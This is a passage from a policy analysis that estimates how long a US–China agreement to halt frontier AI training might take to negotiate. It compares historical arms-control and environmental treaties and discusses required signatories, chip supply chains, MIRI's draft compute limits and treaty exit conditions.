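The NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and START I restricted weapons and required inspections, so they are better models for CHARTS than the four quick agreements, which alone would suggest an AI agreement about nine months after a shock. But the average time for these three treaties depends greatly on when one starts counting.

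| Treaty | Later starting point | Years to signature | Earlier starting point | Years to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First full draft, August 1965 | 2.9 | Irish proposal, October 1958 | 9.7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft, April 1984 | 8.7 | Geneva agenda, August 1968 | 24.4 |
| START I | Talks resumed, March 1985 | 6.4 | Talks opened, June 1982 | 9.1 |
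| Average | | 6.0 | | 14.4 |

Adding the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, another restrictive treaty with inspectors, lowers the two averages less than one might expect, to 5.2 and 12.3 years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, 2.7 years after talks resumed and six years after they first opened. The case is still important because it shows that two rivals, helped by a new leader in Moscow and an earlier round of talks, can agree to destroy a whole class of weapons and admit inspectors in under three years.

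These treaties took longer than Guest's four years on either count, but Guest was forecasting what frightened governments would do, and most of these talks did not begin with a shock. Counting from a shock gives much shorter times. The NPT came 3.7 years after China's first test, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came 4.8 years after Iraq killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja in March 1988, both close to Guest's estimate. However, it is easy to pick the right shock with hindsight. In March 1984, almost nine years before the treaty, UN investigators had already confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran.

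Starting from agreements also leaves out the shocks that produced none. The Option Space describes several that alarmed governments but led to no new treaty, including Three Mile Island, the SARS outbreak of 2003, the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Fukushima is a somewhat weaker example, because the conventions adopted after Chernobyl were already in force and left less to agree on. Still, a forecaster in the week after a shock cannot know whether it will lead to a treaty.

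None of the restrictive treaties with inspectors came within two years of the shock that prompted it, and the one attempt to get such an agreement straight after an enormous shock failed. These cases are too few to rule out a two-year agreement on AI, particularly if leaders believed their own survival was at stake. But they make four years look somewhat optimistic for CHARTS, unless the two governments do much of the negotiating before the shock. A limit that each side could check from outside, as with nuclear tests in the atmosphere, might come much sooner. Negotiators would have to find one that still stopped the most dangerous AI development, whereas the test ban let both countries keep building better bombs.

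## Which states must be party

The landmine treaty took only 14 months partly because Canada went ahead without the most reluctant governments. Negotiators on AI could save time the same way, but only by leaving out states whose absence would do little harm. A missing state could ruin the agreement by building dangerous systems itself or by supplying the equipment to others who would. Its absence could also make other governments refuse to join.

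The United States and China are essential on all of these grounds. Even people who would start an agreement without them want both to join eventually. It is less clear which other states an agreement needs, and how soon.

### Builders and suppliers

If the United States and China halted advanced AI development and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues think the next-closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. An agreement could therefore start without a third country, but it would need one soon after. Britain is one obvious candidate because Google DeepMind is based in London, although DeepMind's American parent owns the computers it relies on.

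Other states matter because of their role in the supply chain for AI chips. According to MIRI, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American one dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in advanced chipmaking. China refines most of the world's rare earths and is slowly trying to reproduce the rest of the chain at home.

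The last column of this table is partly guesswork.

| State | Could it build frontier AI? | What it supplies | Would others refuse to join without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Chip designs, memory, chipmaking equipment | China would |
| China | Yes | Rare earths, less advanced chips | The United States would |
| Taiwan | Unlikely soon | Almost all advanced AI processors | Probably not |
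| Netherlands | Unlikely soon | Extreme ultraviolet machines | Probably not |
| South Korea | Perhaps later | High-bandwidth memory | Probably not |
| Japan | Perhaps later | Chemicals and chipmaking equipment | Probably not |
| United Kingdom | Perhaps, with American computers | Some chip designs | China might |

The agreement would need the states that supply finished chips sooner than those that supply chipmaking machines. A country that bought ASML's machines would still need years to build a working chip factory, whereas one that bought finished chips from Taiwan could start training AI as soon as the chips were installed.

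A supplier also doesn't have to sign the whole agreement, as long as it controls its exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By the end of January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of their own equipment, and both had rules in force by September. The United States had leverage, partly because the Dutch company ASML's machines contain American parts. Both countries could probably agree to support an AI agreement just as quickly and without signing a treaty, although it is easier for a country to restrict sales to a rival than to restrict its own AI companies.

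Taiwan is the most important supplier and the most awkward to include, because China claims the island and would object to any text that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to how Taiwan is handled under nuclear controls as a way round this. Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

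The precedent is more reassuring about inspections than about control over chip exports. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. If the same rules applied to Taiwan, China could veto the island's most valuable exports.

### Guest's four formats

Guest compared four ways of bringing the United States and China into an agreement like CHARTS:

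- **Two-Step:** the United States and its key allies agree informally on what they want, then negotiate with China.
- **Bilateral:** the United States and China negotiate alone.
- **Double Treaty:** the United States and its allies sign a treaty among themselves, then turn it into one with China.
- **Third-country agreement:** other states lead and persuade the United States and China to follow.

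Guest thought Two-Step was about 50% likely to be the easiest of these and Bilateral about 30% likely. Another three months of work might have moved either figure by 15 percentage points, and the order would reverse if Two-Step fell and Bilateral rose by that much.

The case for Two-Step is that China would not want to restrict itself while countries such as Britain stayed free to build advanced AI. Bilateral's advantage is that it avoids relying on America's allies, who may be hard to coordinate or may resist a compromise with China that Washington wants. The choice between them depends mostly on whether the allies behave as a single actor. Guest preferred Two-Step to Double Treaty because informal agreements are easier and faster to reach than treaties. Chinese leaders might also feel less slighted under Two-Step than if the allies presented them with a finished treaty.

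Events in 2026 have looked more like Bilateral. Washington and Beijing set up their dialogue and incident channel between themselves. An opening for something like the first half of Two-Step came in June, when Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested at a private lunch at the G7 summit that the United States lead an alliance on AI rules. Canada was in favour, but no binding outcome followed (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

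An alliance like that would be easier to form than CHARTS because it could leave China out, but it could then pause only while it stayed ahead of China.

Guest gave third-country agreements little chance. If the United States and China thought CHARTS was in their interests, they would presumably negotiate it themselves, and if they didn't, other states would have no good way to compel them. The NPT, which began as an Irish proposal, is a partial counterexample, but it mostly restricted other countries.

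### Paying an unworried government to join

As Guest pointed out, one frightened government might be enough if it made side payments to the other government or gave it concessions on unrelated issues. An unworried government might also join because it expected to gain on its rivals or wanted to look like a responsible member of the international community.

Suppose a halt is worth 60 points to a frightened United States, while an unworried China would lose 25 points in growth and military power. Both would be better off if the United States gave up between 25 and 60 points in trade concessions and China gained the same amount. But if three unworried countries had to join and each would lose 25 points, the United States would have to give up at least 75 points for a halt worth 60. Side payments are therefore much better suited to winning over one rival than to assembling a large coalition,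 unless several frightened governments contribute.

The benefits offered in return also have to continue for as long as the restriction does. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors, and fuel oil until the first was ready, in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted eight years, but during that time North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The deal collapsed soon after the United States confronted it about this in 2002.

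A government that joins only for side payments has no reason of its own to comply, so the agreement would probably need stricter inspections than one between two governments that fear advanced AI. China, for example, would value access to advanced chips more than almost anything else the United States could offer as payment, but more chips in China would make a breakout more dangerous.

### MIRI's two-country coalition

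MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 starts with the United States and China and lets other countries join later. Its limits apply to training runs and to the chips that could carry them out:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run above 10²² FLOP but below the bans | Needs approval and monitoring |
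| Cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Existing models have a separate limit because developers have already released the weights of many powerful ones. Nobody can recall those models, but a limit can prevent large improvements to them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster rule would affect few private individuals. Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

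States with many chips need to be party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a 10²² FLOP run takes about a week on 16 H100s, so a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would take almost two years on those chips. A non-member with 10,000 H100s could finish the same run in just over a day.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Other powerful states might join the council later, but only if both agreed. Any country that signed would have to let American and Chinese inspectors approve its larger training runs in person. A small council can change the rules quickly, which matters because the technology changes fast, but the other members would have to accept restrictions they have no vote on. India refused to sign the NPT partly because the treaty divided states into two classes.

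Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, while MIRI argues elsewhere that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption. These positions are compatible, because the signatories could stop other countries from building superintelligence. MIRI thinks that if the signatories included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Other countries' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and signatories would check that nobody was renting chips in the signatories' data centres for banned work.

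Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer states would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would face chip controls, sanctions and import bans on their AI services. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could escalate to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware.

### Whether outsiders could catch up

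One objection is that a country outside the agreement would overtake the countries inside it, and fear of this could stop the agreement from ever starting. MIRI takes this problem seriously and adds that outsiders could cause trouble even without many chips. For example, researchers might move to a country outside the agreement, or a member might secretly send banned work there. Companies in member states could also lobby against an agreement that didn't restrict their foreign competitors.

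Better algorithms are probably the most serious long-term threat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued outside the coalition, in a little over four years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now. MIRI replies that most of this research happens in countries that would be members, and that its draft would make it illegal for their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, so a country with few chips and few experts would need many years to make the same progress. This seems right for most countries, although AI systems that do research could make a shortage of human experts matter much less.

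The reply is weaker for countries that already have large clusters. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres with American chips. MIRI accepts that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips have to join. It expects economic incentives to persuade most of them, because they depend on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. The number of such countries will probably grow, so an agreement reached in 2030 may need more members than one reached in 2027.

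MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with holdouts, but North Korea has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. A similar failure with AI would be unacceptable, since Scher and colleagues want to prevent even a single superintelligence. In MIRI's favour, North Korea could build a bomb with 1940s technology, whereas nobody outside the existing supply chain can currently make the best AI chips.

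Stopping a secret project inside a member state depends on whether inspectors and intelligence agencies can find hidden chips. Adding more members does not by itself solve that problem.

### Starting without the two leaders

Some proposals would have middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, act first. The boldest is a draft agreement meant to work alongside MIRI's verification rules. Its members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import AI services from them. If any country, including the United States or China, crossed an agreed red line in AI research, all members would impose the same penalties at once, rising from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

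The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Its designers hope that as the coalition grew, each superpower would see that joining could badly weaken the other, and that both would eventually join.

The population requirement is harder to meet than it looks. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have well over 20% of the world's output but less than 10% of its population. To meet the requirement, they would need India, or several countries as large as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Including such countries would give the coalition wider legitimacy, but would require persuading governments that have other priorities and few frontier AI companies.

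A second difficulty is that the United States could threaten or reward members one at a time. The countries with the most power over chips are especially exposed, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American protection and the Netherlands is in NATO. Defenders of the plan concede that its first version did not deal with this, and suggest heavy penalties for members that defect. They also accept that sanctions might not deter a superpower that thought superintelligence was two to five years away. A coalition that included the chip suppliers could seriously damage an American or Chinese AI programme, but the suppliers' governments are among the least likely to join against American wishes.

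Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a less confrontational use of the same leverage. Middle powers would support the United States against China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, and would be ready to sell chips and equipment to China if Washington refused. They could also demand a slowdown, but Forethought thinks the United States may refuse, because pausing would be a large sacrifice if it thought the risk of misalignment was low. Their leverage would also shrink as the American economy and military pulled ahead. The plan could easily work against a limit on AI, since threatening to sell China better chips only deters Washington if the middle powers are willing to speed up the AI race.

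Governments have signed something much milder. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing and asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. It does not limit development. The first list of signatories included the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, but not those of the United States, China, Japan or South Korea. The Netherlands signed, so the call had the support of at least one important chip supplier.

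More than 30 countries had signed by October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). Komaitis supports the testing but is less sure about a new institution, and would rather build expertise in many connected bodies, as the internet's engineers did.

The signatories don't seem to be preparing for an economic confrontation. Canada is pursuing its own AI capacity and coalitions on particular issues, according to *Canada's AI Playbook* from the Council on Foreign Relations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also calls for middle powers to have more bargaining power, but advises them not to cut off valuable partnerships.

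Middle powers might not know when a superpower had crossed a red line. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, notes that the most capable models are often unreleased, and urges Canada and the European Union to demand more visibility together. This is a more realistic first goal than an embargo. Middle powers could also test inspection methods on their own data centres, which would save the United States and China time later, whether or not anyone had forced them to negotiate.

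### How membership changes the timeline

Extra parties slow the talks mainly when they have to give something up, as the Chernobyl conventions and the NPT showed. They can also cause delay after signature if the agreement can't take effect without them.

If each required state has a 90% chance of ratifying within three years, independently of the others, the chance that all of them ratify in time is 81% with two states, 48% with seven and 1% with 44. Real governments influence each other, and many would follow once the United States and China had ratified, so the chance would fall less steeply as more states were required. But each required state can also hold out for a better deal, which makes side payments more expensive.

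The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a rule of this kind. It can't enter into force until all 44 states it names have ratified it. These states all took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The aim was to bind every country that might soon test a bomb. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in Geneva in 1996, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

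At the end of 2025, nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still done some good, because its monitoring stations work and few countries have tested nuclear weapons since 1996. But members can't demand on-site inspections until it enters into force, and an AI agreement would depend on inspections much more.

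The NPT needed ratification by only three named states, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, along with any 40 others. It entered into force 20 months after governments began signing, without China or France. Both already had nuclear weapons and did not join until 1992. The treaty now has 191 parties.

| Agreement | What brings it into force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three named states and 40 others | In force after 20 months |
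| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 named states | Not in force after 29 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | In force after 3 years 4 months, with no nuclear-armed members |
| Miotti's AI treaty | Any two states, after 60 days | Draft only |
| Middle-power AI agreement | States with 20% of world output and 20% of population | Draft only |

A treaty that needs very few states to join can enter into force quickly but may have little effect. Two small countries without any AI companies could bring Miotti's treaty into force, and it would change nothing in the United States or China. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed more states to join but has the same weakness, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

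An AI agreement could follow the NPT and name only the states it can't work without. These would include the United States and China, while the chip suppliers could promise export controls separately and other countries could join later. If Scher and colleagues are right that a third country would need a couple of years to catch up, there would be enough time to bring the others in, with little to spare. Winning over other governments took about eighteen months for the NPT, and Plan A allows a year or two.

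Guest expected little delay after signature, giving a 70% chance that within six months CHARTS would be in force or states would mostly be following it informally. That is plausible if two frightened governments only have to wait for each other, but far too optimistic under an entry-into-force rule like the test ban's.

But requiring only a few states to ratify a treaty doesn't guarantee that it will enter into force either. The test ban treaty would still not be in force if it had required only the United States and China to ratify it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and China has never ratified it.

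## Whether a first agreement in principle speeds up later ones

The Bristol report's original guess of one to two years relied partly on governments agreeing in principle first and working out the terms later. This approach has sometimes worked quickly. Iran and six world powers went from an interim nuclear deal to a full one in under twenty months, and governments agreed to binding cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals two and a half years after a first agreement that required none. But climate negotiators took five and a half years to get from their first convention to a protocol, which the United States never ratified.

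### What a first agreement can change

Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (2008), in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, recommend starting with a framework convention, a treaty that sets goals, institutions and procedures but contains few real commitments. States add those later in protocols. They expect the later steps to go faster because states will have already accepted that the problem is international and will have a standing body that can adopt additions more easily than a new conference could. They also expect joint research to help each government work out where its interests lie, and regular meetings to build some trust.

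Governments never took up the idea of a framework agreement for nanotechnology, so a framework evidently needs willing states as much as any other treaty does. *The UNFCCC Model*, a presentation for UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, says later steps also depend on willingness, because the approach gains "only inasmuch as the parties are willing to advance the regime".

An interim deal can also freeze the situation during the talks, which most framework conventions don't do. This matters a great deal if one government grows stronger as the talks go on, because it then has little reason to hurry and its rival has a growing reason to walk out.

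However, a first agreement can reduce the pressure for later ones. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty ended most radioactive fallout in 1963, governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. A weak first text can also become the most that one side will accept, because that side can call any stronger proposal a breach of what everyone agreed.

Announcing future limits may even speed up a race. Suppose the United States and China announce that a later treaty will let each keep half of the AI chips it has on the day of signature. If China has 20 units and buys another 10 during the talks, it will keep 15 instead of 10. The Montreal Protocol on ozone avoided this problem by measuring cuts from 1986, the year before signature. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) explains the early date as a way to prevent cheating. But the negotiators made an exception for factories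 already under construction, mainly to satisfy the Soviet Union. In AI negotiations, states would probably request the same exception for half-built data centres.

| First step | Next step | Interval | Limits in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Iran deal, November 2013 | Full Iran deal, July 2015 | 1 year 8 months | Yes, on Iran's nuclear programme |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | No, only a request for restraint |
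| Vladivostok accord, November 1974 | SALT II, June 1979 (never ratified) | 4 years 7 months | Yes, on missile launchers, under SALT I |
| Climate convention, June 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | 5 years 6 months | No, only a voluntary aim |
| Kyoto Protocol, December 1997 | Paris Agreement, December 2015 | 18 years | Yes, for some richer countries from 2008 |

### Ozone: from Vienna to Montreal

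Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists realised that they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and from 1983 asked other countries to do the same. The European Community, which had large producers to protect, refused. By early 1985 negotiators had a draft convention on research and cooperation but no agreement on limits.

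Governments adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (UNEP, 1985) in Vienna on 22 March 1985, along with a separate resolution on CFCs. In the resolution, they asked UNEP, the UN's environment programme, to convene a working group on a protocol, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of controls, and authorised a conference to adopt the protocol "if possible in 1987". They also urged each other to control emissions in the meantime.

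Twenty states signed the convention at the time, and most did not rush to ratify it, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*. It entered into force only in September 1988, a year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so the convention's own institutions cannot explain how quickly the protocol followed. The resolution was more useful because it let the work continue without waiting for ratification.

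Formal talks on the protocol opened in December 1986 and finished nine months later. The United States had proposed a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut by 1998. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* credits the Vienna resolution with making quick action possible after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. I think this gives the resolution too much credit. Nineteen months passed between that report and the formal talks, which was ample time to set up a working group from nothing. UNEP had already created one in 1981 without a convention to build on.

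Other changes in those months probably mattered more. Sunstein (2007) thinks the vivid image of a hole in the ozone layer transformed the politics. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks because it did not fit their models. Both accounts could be right, since the hole could have alarmed the public while scientists were still checking it. American industry also accepted international controls in September 1986, after progress on substitutes for CFCs.

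The Montreal Protocol was an unusually easy decision for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency put its cost to Americans at $21 billion and its benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at $3,575 billion. If the United States made the cuts and nobody else did, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion. Sunstein points out that the United States would gain by acting alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Poorer countries had less to gain, so they received money and a ten-year delay. A country that halted AI development alone would mostly give its rival the lead, so the ozone case is a poor guide to how soon a second AI agreement would follow the first.

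### The same format applied to climate

The climate convention followed the ozone model closely. Governments wrote it in 18 months because the UN General Assembly wanted it ready for the Rio summit of June 1992. It set only a voluntary aim for richer countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Its members decided in Berlin in April 1995 that this was inadequate and opened talks on binding targets, which they adopted in Kyoto in December 1997.

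Here the first agreement did constrain the second. To attract almost every country, the 1992 text had given richer and poorer states different responsibilities, and the Berlin mandate ruled out new commitments for the poorer ones. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any protocol on those terms. Sunstein attributes American opposition to the expectation that Kyoto would cost the United States a lot and bring it relatively little benefit. These explanations overlap, because exempting China and India reduced what Americans would get for their money.

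Kyoto's first targets covered only 2008 to 2012, which was meant to force governments to agree on new ones. They gave themselves until 2009 but produced only voluntary pledges in Copenhagen. A second set of Kyoto targets covered 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that contained them entered into force on the last day of 2020. Governments began a new round of talks in Durban in December 2011 with a four-year limit, which they met in Paris, partly by letting each country choose its own target. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and it is due to leave the 1992 climate convention as well in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

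Ozone negotiators needed two and a half years, and climate negotiators needed more than twice as long. The difference came mostly from what the most important governments expected to lose and gain, not from the format, which was nearly the same in both cases.

### Vladivostok and the missing word

SALT I froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers from 1972 until October 1977. Talks on a permanent successor began in November 1972. Two years later, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and agreed on an outline for it. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, including 1,320 missiles carrying several warheads aimed at separate targets. According to the U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, which reproduces the document recording the deal, the two leaders hoped to sign a treaty in 1975.

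SALT II was not signed until June 1979. The main disputes delaying it were over a new Soviet bomber, known in the West as Backfire, and American cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. The cruise missile dispute arose partly because SALT I had not covered those weapons. The United States announced a long-range one for submarines in 1972, the year SALT I was signed.

The written record of the Vladivostok deal made this worse. The Americans thought they had agreed to count long-range ballistic missiles carried by bombers. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal warned Henry Kissinger that the Soviet draft also covered cruise missiles, since it referred to all air-to-surface missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. Kissinger initialled a text with that wording. The Los Angeles Times' *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok* calls the loss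 of the word "ballistic" "a colossal screw-up". Each cruise missile would count towards the American allowance of 2,400, so 100 bombers carrying 20 apiece would use up 2,000 of it, whereas the same bombers would count as 100 under the treaty the two sides finally signed.

Vladivostok also limited how ambitious the treaty could be. The ceiling on missiles with several warheads was well above what either side had in 1974, so both could keep building them. When Jimmy Carter's new administration proposed much deeper cuts in March 1977, the Soviets rejected them as inconsistent with Vladivostok, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also rejected a second American proposal, which kept the Vladivostok numbers but postponed the disputes over Backfire and cruise missiles. The final treaty would have lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250, a cut of about 6%.

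Still, the accord gave negotiators something to return to after a change of president, and without it Carter's team might have started over. The Senate never voted on SALT II because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing. Both governments said they would follow it anyway, but Ronald Reagan abandoned it in 1986.

### Iran, and a summit in Singapore

On 24 November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal would last six months and could be renewed by agreement. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5%, get rid of its most highly enriched stock and install no more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors could visit its two enrichment plants daily. In return Iran received sanctions relief worth about $7 billion, but most of its oil money abroad stayed frozen.

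The parties hoped to finish a full deal within a year. They extended the interim terms twice, missed their last deadline by two weeks, and concluded the deal on 14 July 2015. This was very fast for a text with such detailed limits and inspections.

The interim deal and the full one had some of the same causes. Sanctions had badly damaged Iran's economy, voters had elected Hassan Rouhani in June 2013 on a promise to improve relations, and senior American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman since that March. But the interim deal probably also helped bring about the full one. Without the freeze, each month of talks would have brought Iran closer to being able to make a bomb quickly, and Congress would have had good reason to impose new sanctions and end the negotiations. The IAEA's monthly reports also showed that Iran was complying.

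The interim text also settled the hardest question of principle. Several UN Security Council resolutions had demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and the parties now accepted that a final deal would allow some. Israel's government considered this a terrible concession, and it was hard to take back. It also let negotiators spend the next twenty months arguing about how much enrichment to allow instead of whether to allow any.

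Lists of first agreements that led to second ones leave out those that led to nothing. In Singapore in June 2018, Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un agreed to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". They did not define the phrase or set a date, and there was no formal limit on North Korea's production of bomb material. Their next summit, in Hanoi eight months later, collapsed over how many facilities North Korea would close and how many sanctions the United States would lift. Trump and Kim had agreed on a goal that each understood differently, much as Ford and Brezhnev had done with missiles.

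In the two fast pairs, the governments that most needed to act still had strong reasons to finish after the first step. Iran wanted the rest of its money, and the United States stood to gain a great deal from cutting CFCs. The Vienna Convention probably saved a few months at most, whereas the interim Iran deal may well have kept the talks going. The Iran deal is a limited model for AI, though, because only Iran had to restrict its own programme, and the other governments offered concessions in return.

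### Expiry dates and who gains from delay

An expiry date on a first agreement can keep negotiators working if both sides would be worse off when it lapsed. Suppose a temporary halt to AI training is worth 55 points to the United States, which keeps its lead, and 20 to China. A permanent deal would be worth 60 and 40, and a return to racing 10 to each. If the halt can continue indefinitely, the United States gains only 5 points from a permanent deal and may let the talks drag on. If the halt is about to expire, the United States gains 50 points from a deal, because the alternative is racing. The risk is that the talks fail and the halt expires.

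A deadline puts less pressure on negotiators if everyone expects an extension. According to the Ford Presidential Library, SALT I's expiry in 1977 pushed both sides towards a successor, but when the date came they announced that they would go on observing the old limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's expiry date had more effect. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so in 1995 states without nuclear weapons could ask for something in return for extending it. They got, among other things, a promise to finish a comprehensive test ban treaty by 1996, and negotiators finished the text that year.

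Review clauses let an agreement improve without a crisis. Under the Montreal Protocol, independent experts regularly assess the science and the available substitutes, and members can tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new text. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which states must ratify. Benedick says the list has grown from 8 chemicals to more than 90. An AI agreement could similarly let members vote to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve.

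### Finke's comparison of exit conditions

A government may be more willing to accept a limit if it knows how the limit could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used in training, and asks when the parties should relax it. Finke surveyed the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies what would count as success and end the treaty. The terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

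Finke rates seven possible conditions on four criteria. "Accuracy" is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop, and "verifiability" is how easily everyone can tell it has been met. "Sovereignty" is how much freedom it leaves each government, and "precedent" is how well similar terms have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
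|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

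Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. None of the conditions rates high on both accuracy and verifiability. "Progress in preparedness", which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, comes closest, but experts don't yet agree on how much progress would be enough. If the condition is an absence of incidents, anyone who wants to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

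Finke therefore combines several of the conditions. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions before the cap expired, they could extend it for two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This clause would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the clause out.

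Finke would impose limits at once and postpone the decision about when to lift them, whereas governments negotiating on ozone in Vienna postponed the limits themselves. Finke's approach suits AI much better, because an unrestricted technology could change a great deal in two and a half years of talks.

But the cap ends after five years unless members agree to extend it, so a government that wants to race only has to reject every proposed condition until then and refuse the extension. Finke also notes that developers who expected the cap to end would spend the last part of the period preparing for a surge. It would be safer for the cap to continue unless members agreed to lift it, although some governments might then refuse to sign.

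Four months' notice is also short. Most of the international agreements in a sample of 86 that Finke cites required longer. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years, so when Japan gave notice in December 1934, its rivals had until the end of 1936 to prepare. With AI, a member could prepare secretly before giving notice, leaving the others only four months to catch up.

### What a first AI agreement would need to contain

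To follow the Iranian pattern, a first AI agreement would have to restrict development from the start and leave both governments with strong reasons to finish the job. It would need terms like these:

- **An immediate halt to the largest training runs.** The limit should be one that each side can check reasonably well with existing methods, even if it misses some dangerous work.
- **A baseline date in the past.** Any later quotas for chips should depend on what each country had before the talks, with an explicit rule for data centres under construction.
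- **Answers in principle to the hardest questions.** The governments would have to say whether the United States may keep some of its lead, and whether foreign inspectors may enter data centres. They would also need a single agreed text, unlike the differing statements with which they announced their AI dialogue in 2026.
- **A working group and a date for the next conference.** The group should start work immediately, without waiting for ratification.
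- **A short term, with most of the rewards held back.** China might receive a few advanced chips at first and many more under the final deal. The United States would need something to wait for as well, such as permanent inspection rights.
- **A way to tighten the limits quickly.** Otherwise better algorithms could make the first threshold useless while negotiators were still discussing the second.

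Most of the difficult bargaining would then come before the first agreement, so this route would leave much less to negotiate later than the phrase "agreement in principle" suggests. The interim Iran deal came eight months after the secret talks in Oman became serious, and the full deal came twenty months after that. At the same pace, AI companies would stop their largest training runs within a year of serious talks starting, and governments would have lasting rules in a little over two years. Two rivals that both had to stop would probably need longer, and most of the extra time would come before the halt.

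## Whether the trigger has already happened

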